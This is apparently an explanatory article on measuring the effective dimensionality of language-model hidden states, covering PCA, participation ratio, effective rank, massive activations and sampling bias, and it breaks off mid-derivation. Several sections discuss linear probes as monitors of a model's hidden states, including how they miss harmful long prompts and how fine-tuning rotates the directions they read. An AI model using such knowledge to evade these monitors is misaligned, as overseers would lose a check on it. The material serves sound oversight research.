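# Effective dimensionality of neural network representations and its consequences for fine-tuning and oversight

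## Hidden states, principal directions and variance

The effective dimensionality of a neural network's representations measures how many independent directions its internal activity uses to any substantial degree. A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, often several thousand to a list. These numbers do not vary independently, and across many lists from one model, most of the variation usually lies along far fewer directions than a list has entries. The tools for measuring this come from statistics, where people have used them for over a century to simplify large tables of data. Effective dimensionality matters for AI safety because developers change a model's behaviour by adjusting the weights that produce these numbers, and an overseer can try to read the numbers directly.

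### Hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token. That vector is the token's hidden state, also called an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a running sum:

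$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention step adds information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

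A model's width is the number of coordinates in its hidden state. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models whose width ranges from 1,536 for the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, to 6,144 for the largest, with 375 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096.

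The architecture gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of a hidden state to stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of hidden states, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, and get a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. (The argument sets aside some details of normalisation, and in trained models a few coordinates do take extreme values.) It is therefore more natural to study directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates.

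### From many hidden states to a spectrum

Measuring variation requires many hidden states. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, collect them in the usual way. They run a model on a fixed pool of text that it was not trained on, pick one layer, and stack the hidden states of all $N$ tokens as the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the width of the layer.

The next step is centring: subtract from each column its own mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. One could instead subtract the mean of each row, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, note that the two choices generally lead to different dimensions. Column centring is the one that isolates how hidden states differ from one input to another. The covariance matrix then collects how the coordinates vary together:

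$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

The covariance matrix is a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two coordinates vary together.

Now take any direction, written as a vector $a$ of length one. The variance of the hidden states along it is $a^\top \Sigma a$. Which direction makes this largest? Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the short derivation. Maximising $a^\top \Sigma a$ while holding the length of $a$ at one leads to the equation

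$$\Sigma a = \lambda a$$

which says that $a$ must be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Putting this back into the formula for the variance gives $a^\top \Sigma a = \lambda$. The eigenvalue therefore *is* the variance along its eigenvector. Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to those already found gives $d$ principal directions in all, and their eigenvalues in falling order make up the covariance spectrum. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the coordinates, so each one divided by the sum is the share of variance along its direction.

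Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The leading direction weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it represents overall size, and it accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The second contrasts the length of a tooth with its height and width, and accounts for another 16.7%. Together, these two directions account for 95.5% of the variance in the nine measurements.

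The method is sensitive to the units of each coordinate, a weakness that carries over to language models. Multiplying a single coordinate by ten increases its variance a hundredfold, which can be enough to pull the leading direction towards it. Statisticians often divide every column by its standard deviation first, but that produces a different spectrum with no simple relation to the original. Liu and colleagues keep the covariance matrix and divide the eigenvalues by their sum, which removes the overall scale of a layer but leaves differences in scale between coordinates.

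### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had a width of two, and four tokens gave the hidden states (5, 6), (1, 4), (4, 7) and (2, 3). The mean is (3, 5). Subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The squares of the first coordinate sum to 10, those of the second also sum to 10, and the products of the two sum to 8. Dividing by $N-1=3$ gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10/3 & 8/3 \\ 8/3 & 10/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

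The eigenvalues solve $(10/3-\lambda)^2 = (8/3)^2$, so they are 6 and 2/3. The eigenvalue 6 belongs to the diagonal direction (1, 1), along which both coordinates rise together. The eigenvalue 2/3 belongs to (1, −1), along which one rises as the other falls. The total variance is 20/3, and 90% of it lies along the diagonal. Each coordinate carries exactly half of the total variance, so looking at them one at a time would not show this concentration.

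Centring matters here too. Without subtracting the mean, the same calculation puts about 98% of the total on one direction, which points roughly from the origin towards (3, 5). This direction mostly reflects where the cloud is rather than how it spreads.

The four points have two dimensions by a strict count, because they do not lie on a line. Effective dimension is a softer count that weights each direction by its share of the variance. One simple version divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1.11 for the four points. The leading direction holds 90% of their variance, and the second direction holds the other 10%. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) applies this version to real hidden states and rightly cautions that a value near one means that the leading direction dominates, not that the space of hidden states is one-dimensional.

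### Singular values and rank

The weights of a model are also matrices, but they play a different role. A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Any such matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the rank of the matrix is the number of them that are not zero. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

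Its singular values are 5 and 0, so its rank is one. It maps every input to a multiple of (2, 1), and inputs along (2, −1) to zero. The right-hand side writes the matrix as the product of a single column and a single row. In general, a matrix has rank $r$ if $r$ is the smallest number of such products that sum to it.

Each covariance eigenvalue equals the square of a singular value of the centred matrix of hidden states, divided by $N-1$. In the example above, the singular values are about 4.24 and 1.41, a ratio of three to one, while the variances have a ratio of nine to one. A count based on singular values therefore gives weak directions more weight than a count based on eigenvalues, and published figures use both.

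Rank is a fragile description of data because tiny changes can alter it. If the bottom-right entry of the small matrix changes from 2 to 2.001, the rank rises to two, although the new singular value is only about 0.0004. Chun and colleagues make the same point about covariance, where adding one tiny eigenvalue to a set of $D$ equal eigenvalues raises the rank to $D+1$ but barely changes a soft count. Hidden states almost always have a little variance in every direction, so people who study them prefer soft counts. Exact rank can still be meaningful for a change in weights, because a developer can choose it in advance.

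### How developers train a model, and what a probe reads

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and general language ability. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from the pretrained weights and aims at particular behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with good answers, and training raises the probability the model gives those answers. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a common form in which each example also includes a worked rationale. Fine-tuning usually uses much less data than pretraining. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, it used about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining.

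In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts rather than imitating a supplied answer. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be very simple when a program can check the result. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that rewards the model only if its response passes the check, for instance by matching the known answer to a mathematics problem. Developers now use such checks widely. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and has a model judge attempts against a rubric where no such check exists.

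A linear probe is a small linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, without changing the model. The probe is a direction $w$. It computes $w^\top h$ for each token, averages over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, −1) gives −1 for the tokens (5, 6) and (2, 3), and −3 for the other two. A threshold of −2 would separate the two pairs, even though this direction has only a tenth of the variance.

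Probes need little extra compute because the model already computes the hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of probe for detecting cyber misuse. The best were more elaborate than a linear probe. They made fewer errors than a language model doing the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini. However, the researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

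### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "low-dimensional" models and "low-rank" training often confuse three different numbers. The effective dimension of activations describes the hidden states a model produces on some body of text. The rank of a weight update describes the difference between a weight matrix before and after training. The number of trained parameters is the number of values that could be adjusted during training.

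A small case pulls them apart. Take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and suppose that the hidden states entering it have an effective dimension of 50 on some set of documents. A developer could fine-tune this matrix in several ways:

| What the developer trains | Trained parameters | Rank of the update | Effective dimension of the incoming hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number that rescales the whole matrix | 1 | up to 4,096 | 50 |
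| One column and one row, whose product is added to the matrix | 8,192 | 1 | 50 |
| Every entry | 16,777,216 | up to 4,096 | 50 |

An update's rank and the number of trained parameters are different quantities, since training a single number can produce an update of full rank and training 8,192 numbers can produce an update of rank one. The last column stays fixed because the hidden states that enter a layer depend only on the text and on earlier layers, which the developer has not changed. Hidden states in later layers may well change. LoRA, the most common method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, adds a modest number of column-and-row products of this kind, so it limits both the rank and the parameter count, but neither is a measurement of the model's activations.

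Adding the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$ to a matrix changes its output for a hidden state $h$ by $u$ times $v^\top h$. How much the update's effect varies between tokens therefore depends on how much the hidden states vary along $v$. For the four points above, $v^\top h$ is 11, 5, 11 and 5 when $v=(1,1)$, and −1, −3, −3 and −1 when $v=(1,-1)$. Both updates have rank one and the same number of parameters, but the spread between tokens is three times as large in the first case.

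### Why this bears on oversight

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to change its behaviour, for example to make it better at mathematics or less willing to help with an attack. Overseers want to know what else changed as a result. Behavioural tests can show this only for the situations that someone thought to test. Probes provide additional evidence from the model's hidden states, without overseers having to trust the model's own statements.

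Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that a probe reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports tests on four model families. In each family, a probe for harmful requests was trained on the pretrained model and then applied to two models derived from it, one fine-tuned for chat and the other trained to imitate a reasoning model. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but the old probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. The probes were still not reliable, because on a separate set of prompts they flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

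The concentration of variance in a few directions raises two questions. The first is whether it explains which changes fine-tuning makes easily and what else those changes disturb. The second is how much an overseer can learn about a model from linear probes on its hidden states, or from comparing its weights before and after training.

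## How effective dimension is measured

Researchers measure effective dimension in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of more than 300 on the same hidden states. Most measures summarise the covariance spectrum. The exception is local dimension, which uses distances between neighbouring hidden states.

Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues, and let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$. If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, every soft count described below equals $k$. The counts differ only in how they treat unequal shares.

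### Soft counts

The simplest count, which came to 1.11 for the four points in two dimensions, is the stable rank:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) defines the stable rank of any matrix as the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the centred matrix of hidden states, this equals the ratio above.

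The stable rank does not depend on how the variance outside the leading direction is distributed. Eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give a stable rank of 2, and so do eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0, although the variance lies along two directions in the first case and three in the second.

The participation ratio takes every direction into account:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

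If we pick a direction at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance, and then pick again, the chance of getting the same direction twice is $\sum_i p_i^2$. With $k$ equal directions the chance is $1/k$, so its inverse is a natural count of directions. The four points had shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives $1/0.82$, or 1.22. Squaring makes small directions contribute very little, so a direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.0001 to the sum.

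Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, use entropy instead, which measures how unpredictable the random pick is:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

For the four points, the effective rank is 1.38. The direction with 1% of the variance now adds 0.046 to the entropy, so many weak directions together can raise the effective rank considerably. Roy and Vetterli also give the effective rank a concrete meaning. If we take $R$ independent random vectors with this covariance and multiply one component from each, in every combination, the result has $d^R$ directions. When $R$ is large, roughly (effective rank)$^R$ of them are enough to approximate it almost perfectly.

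Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, points out that these three counts belong to one family:

$$n_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The effective rank is the limit as $q$ approaches 1, the participation ratio is the case $q=2$, and the stable rank is the limit as $q$ goes to infinity. Raising $q$ gives large shares more influence, so the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, and the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 people in the United States, Del Giudice found an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a stable rank of 4.4. He recommends the effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower figure, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes.

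RankMe applies the entropy formula to singular values. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right), \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values of a centred matrix are proportional to the square root of the variance, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance has a tenth of its weight. For the four points, the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and RankMe is 1.75.

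In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure to pick out good training runs of image models without labelled data. They did not centre the matrix. Across 110 models, a higher RankMe generally went with better accuracy among models trained by the same method. They advise against using it to compare training methods, because accuracy depends on more than rank.

### Thresholds and decay rates

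Another approach is to count directions from the top until they hold a set share of the variance, often 95%:

$$k_{95} = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i \leq k} p_i \geq 0.95\right\}$$

One measure of effective dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. This is easy to explain, but the threshold is arbitrary. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes 80% as a common choice in neuroscience. When a spectrum has a long tail of weak directions, moving the threshold greatly changes the result.

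The power-law decay exponent is not a count at all. Eigenvalues often fall roughly as

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

On a plot of $\ln \lambda_i$ against $\ln i$, this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means that variance is more concentrated. If $\alpha = 2$, the participation ratio stays below 2.5 however many directions there are. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the exponent alongside an entropy count, and note that the exponent does not change with the width of the model. The exponent does rely on the spectrum being close to a power law, and its value depends on which eigenvalues go into the fit. Garrido and colleagues object that the power-law assumption fails when representations collapse onto a few directions.

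### One spectrum, very different numbers

Suppose a layer has width 4,096 and its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096, which is a power law with exponent 1. The right-hand column of the table extends this spectrum to 8,192 directions.

| Measure | 4,096 directions | 8,192 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 56 |
| Effective rank | 431 | 657 |
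| Directions holding 95% of the variance | 2,630 | 5,070 |
| RankMe | 3,140 | 6,220 |
| Power-law exponent | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues add up to about 8.90, and their squares add up to about 1.64. The stable rank is the sum divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1, so it is about 8.90. The participation ratio is much larger, about 48, because it is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares, $8.90^2/1.64$.

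The measures differ in how much weight they give to the weakest directions. The leading direction accounts for 61% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, so it largely determines the participation ratio. It accounts for 11% of the variance, which the effective rank uses, and only 0.8% of the sum of singular values, which RankMe uses. The weakest 2,048 directions, half of the total, account for about 0.015% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, 8% of the variance and 30% of the sum of singular values. That 30% share is why RankMe is close to the full width, even though each of these directions has almost no variance.

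The 95% count is high because the first 48 directions account for half of the variance, while the rest is spread over many more. Reaching 80% takes about 690 directions, and reaching 90% takes about 1,680.

None of these numbers is the layer's true dimension. A participation ratio of 48 is a reasonable estimate of how many directions dominate the variance, but a bad guide to how many can be deleted, because the other 4,048 still hold half of the variance. The table also shows that a wider model can have a higher effective rank even when its spectrum follows the same law.

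### When one direction holds nearly everything

If one of a layer's 1,024 directions holds 99.5% of the variance and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 1.005, the participation ratio is 1.01 and the effective rank is about 1.07. One direction is enough to pass the 95% threshold. RankMe, however, is about 227, because it takes square roots of the variances, which gives the weak directions 69% of the total weight.

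Deleting the dominant direction would raise every soft count to 1,023. Deleting a column from a matrix can never raise its ordinary rank, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that it can raise the stable rank. The rest of the cloud may therefore be spread across many directions even when a soft count is near one.

Real models come close to this example. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports an effective rank of 1.06 and a RankMe of 120 at a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a width of 1,024.

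The usual cause is a few very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a coordinate of a hidden state whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four values in a short text met the definition. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such values remain widespread in language models and traces their onset to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward step.

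LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged. They are nearly constant, so they reveal little about what a text says. If a measurement of dimension includes them, an effective rank of 1.07 would correctly describe where the variance lies but would be misleading about how many directions distinguish one ordinary token from another.

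### Centring and per-token normalisation

Centring would remove a near-constant value if every token had it, but only a few do. Suppose that one token in 256 has the value 2,500 in one coordinate, that the others have values near zero there, and that each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean of that one coordinate is about 10, so centring leaves about 2,490 for the unusual token and about −10 for the rest. The coordinate's variance is still about 24,300, while the variances of all the others add up to 369, so it holds 98.5% of the total variance after centring.

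The effect is just as strong without centring. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long hidden state forces the leading singular value to dominate. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between the first hidden state and hidden state $i$. The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the greatest sum of squared projections onto any single direction. Choosing the direction of the first hidden state gives

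$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert h_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i \geq M$$

The squared singular values sum to $M+R$, so the largest makes up at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total. If the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the other 255, that share is at least 99.97%.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B. They removed what the first feed-forward step adds to the starting token, which kept the length of that token's vector close to that of the others. The spectrum's entropy score then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas it dropped to 0.02 in the unaltered model.

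Per-token normalisation is a less invasive remedy because it changes only the measurement, not the model. It divides each hidden state by its length before computing the covariance. In the example with 256 tokens, the unusual token then has the same length as the others and contributes about 0.4% of the total. In Wang's measurements, normalisation raised the effective rank of the middle layer from 1.06 to 309.

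Normalising hidden states discards real differences in their lengths, so the result describes only their directions. Direction is often more relevant, since most language models rescale each hidden state in a similar way before passing it to a layer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also reduce the effect of a massive activation, but it would erase differences in variance that the spectrum is meant to show.

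### Reading a reported figure

Papers use the name RankMe for two different quantities, both based on Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which is defined for the singular values of any matrix. Applying their formula to the matrix of hidden states gives the RankMe of Garrido and colleagues. Applying it to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, gives the effective rank as defined above. Li and colleagues compute this second version and call it RankMe, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) follows them. If the covariance eigenvalues are $1/i$ over 4,096 directions, the first version is 3,140 and the second is 431.

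It is safest to identify a measure by its formula, not its name. Two figures are comparable only if both use eigenvalues or both use singular values, with the same centring and normalisation. Comparisons also depend on whether the figures are scaled by width. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) divides effective rank by the number of coordinates, so its figures are fractions rather than counts.

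Stable rank is easy to miscalculate in a similar way. Using the covariance matrix in the general formula, instead of the matrix of hidden states, squares the eigenvalues and changes the result from 8.9 to 1.64 for the same spectrum.

The leading direction's share of the variance, $p_1$, gives a quick check on a reported participation ratio, which can never exceed $1/p_1^2$. If one direction holds half of the variance, the participation ratio is at most 4. The effective rank has no such limit, and could still be in the hundreds if the other half is spread across thousands of weak directions.

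### Local dimension

All of these measures are linear and describe the hidden states as a whole. Local dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a hidden state to others nearby. Many papers call this intrinsic dimension, but Ipsen and Saibaba use that term for the stable rank computed from a covariance matrix, and in work on fine-tuning the term means a number of trained parameters.

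The most common estimator comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point it needs only the distance to the nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to the second nearest, $r_2$. Suppose that points near a given one are spread evenly in $m$ dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. Volume in $m$ dimensions grows as the $m$-th power of the radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within a distance $r_2/\mu$ is $\mu^{-m}$. In other words,

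$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-m}$$

For half of the points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. That fraction falls to a quarter on a plane and to about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. It does not depend on how densely the points are packed.

To estimate $m$, one computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for every point and sorts the ratios. Let $F$ be the fraction of ratios no larger than $\mu$. Taking logarithms gives

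$$-\ln(1-F) = m \ln \mu$$

so the slope of a straight line through the origin is the estimate. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of ratios, which can make the fit unstable. With 2,500 points, the method gave 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

A curved line shows how far local and global dimension can diverge. Let $t$ run from 0 to $2\pi$, and define a point in 100 dimensions by

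$$h(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$$

The single number $t$ fixes the point, so this is a closed loop with a local dimension of one, which a few thousand points would be enough to detect. But every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal, and the stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and RankMe are all exactly 100. These measures are high because the loop bends through every direction of the space. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar case in recordings from mice, where neural activity followed a ring that tracked where the animal's head was pointing, but the ring was so twisted that it took up many linear dimensions.

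The local dimension can also be higher than the participation ratio. A cloud of points with one dominant direction and 1,023 weak ones can have a participation ratio of 1.01. But given enough points, neighbours are so close together along the dominant direction that most of the distance between them is in the weak directions, which makes the local dimension high.

Local dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured, and the number of points sets that scale. Facco and colleagues showed this by adding faint noise in 20 other directions to a plane. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose.

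*Less is More* (2025) adapts the method to language models by running it separately on each token's neighbourhood. Its tests on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, used 60,000 hidden states from 7,000 passages and the 128 nearest neighbours of each state. Exact duplicates must be removed first because they would make $r_1$ zero. The estimates varied widely from token to token, which a layer's average hides. They also depend on the number of hidden states and the size of the neighbourhoods, so comparing two models requires the same settings for both.

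## What a limited sample does to the measured spectrum

Researchers have to estimate the covariance spectrum from a finite number of hidden states. This biases estimates of the largest eigenvalues upward and the smallest downward, so hidden states usually look lower-dimensional than they are.

A limited sample distorts the measured spectrum because the principal directions depend on the sample. The leading direction is the one along which these particular hidden states vary most, so its measured variance is partly real and partly due to chance. With only 100 hidden states of 4,096 coordinates each, the centred points lie in at most 99 dimensions, so no soft count of dimensions can exceed 99, whatever the true dimension of the layer.

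### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Suppose that a layer had no structure at all. Its $d$ coordinates are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and we collect $N$ independent hidden states. Every true eigenvalue is then $\sigma^2$. When $d$ and $N$ are both large, the measured eigenvalues spread out between two edges, which depend only on the noise variance and on the ratio $c = d/N$:

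$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which dates from 1967. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) also gives the density of eigenvalues between the edges:

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 c\,\lambda}$$

If there are more coordinates than samples ($c > 1$), a fraction $1 - 1/c$ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

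For a width of 4,096, a noise variance of 1 and 8,192 hidden states, $c = 4{,}096/8{,}192 = 0.5$. All 4,096 true eigenvalues are 1, but the measured ones range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The measured participation ratio is 2,731 instead of 4,096.

We can get that figure without the density. The denominator of the participation ratio is the sum of squared eigenvalues, which for a covariance matrix equals the sum of its squared entries. The 4,096 diagonal entries are all close to 1. The off-diagonal entries should be zero, but each has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.011. There are 16.8 million of them, so their squares add up to about 2,048. The sum of squares is therefore about 6,144 rather than 4,096, and the participation ratio is $4{,}096^2/6{,}144$, or about 2,731. In general, pure noise gives a participation ratio of $d/(1+c)$.

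The next table applies the law to other sample sizes. The true value of all three soft counts is 4,096.

| Hidden states | $c$ | Measured eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 1 to 9, and 75% at zero | 819 | 904 | 455 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 2,048 | 2,484 | 1,024 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2,731 | 3,190 | 1,406 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3,724 | 3,896 | 2,364 |
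| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 4,055 | 4,076 | 3,385 |

The stable rank is the least accurate measure because it depends on the largest eigenvalue, which sampling inflates most. It is still 17% too low with a hundred hidden states per coordinate.

### When a real direction stands out

Real hidden states have structure, and the simplest way to model it is to add a spike, which is one direction with variance $\ell > 1$ when every other direction has variance 1. Can we find that direction in a sample?

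Only if it is strong enough. The measured spectrum has an eigenvalue above the noise if

$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{c}$$

Below this threshold, the leading eigenvalue sits at the upper edge of the noise, as it would without a spike, and the measured leading direction is almost perpendicular to the true one. The change at the threshold is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, credits the transition to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), and the formulas for the measured direction to Paul (2007) and to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011).

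Above the threshold, the spike appears at

$$\lambda = \ell\left(1 + \frac{c}{\ell - 1}\right)$$

and the squared overlap between the measured direction and the true one is

$$\frac{1 - c/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + c/(\ell-1)}$$

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the measured and true directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.71, and a true variance of 3 appears as 3.75 with a squared overlap of 0.7, which means the measured direction is 33 degrees away from the true one.

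| True variance of the spike | Measured variance | Squared overlap | Variance of new hidden states along the measured direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91 (edge of the noise) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 10.56 | 0.94 | 9.47 |

The last column is $1 + (\ell - 1) \times (\text{squared overlap})$. The measured variance exceeds both the variance along the true direction and the variance new text would show along the measured direction. For a true variance of 3, it is too high by 0.75 and 1.35, respectively.

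Rearranging the threshold gives the sample size needed to detect a spike, $N > d/(\ell-1)^2$. At a width of 4,096, detecting a direction with 10% more variance than the background takes more than 409,600 hidden states.

Papers define the strength of a spike differently. In the formulas above, $\ell$ is the total variance along the direction. *ePCA* (2016) uses the excess over the noise, so its threshold is $\sqrt{c}$ rather than $1 + \sqrt{c}$. Both definitions are correct, but they are easy to mix up. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) defines strength as the excess but gives the threshold for the total. Applying that threshold to the excess at $c = 0.5$ would wrongly dismiss spikes with true total variances between 1.71 and 2.71.

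The slip does not affect Ettori's compression method, which keeps only the directions whose measured eigenvalues exceed the upper edge of the noise, then retrains the smaller network to match the original. On BERT-base, a small language model, this removed about 81% of the parameters while average accuracy on three tasks rose slightly.

Placing the edge requires an estimate of the noise variance, which introduces its own error. The usual estimate is the average of the eigenvalues that remain after removing the spikes. It is slightly too low because removing each measured spike also removes some noise variance, 0.75 in the example above. *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (2013) derives a correction and reports that the bias was still significant with 1,500 dimensions and 1,000 samples. Ettori instead starts from a chosen quantile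 of the measured eigenvalues, so the line between spikes and noise depends partly on a tuning choice. Quantiles near the median worked best, while higher ones removed too much and reduced accuracy.

### The bias of the participation ratio

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes pure noise, but the participation ratio has a bias that we can work out for almost any spectrum. Chun and colleagues show that

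$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{samples}} + \frac{1}{\text{neurons}} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

A neuron here means one coordinate of the hidden state. To see where the law comes from, leave out the centring step, as they do, and let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between hidden states $i$ and $j$, meaning the product of their values averaged over all $Q$ coordinates. The $N \times N$ matrix of similarities has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, so it gives the same participation ratio. If all hidden states have the same length, we can scale them so that $K_{ii} = 1$. Then

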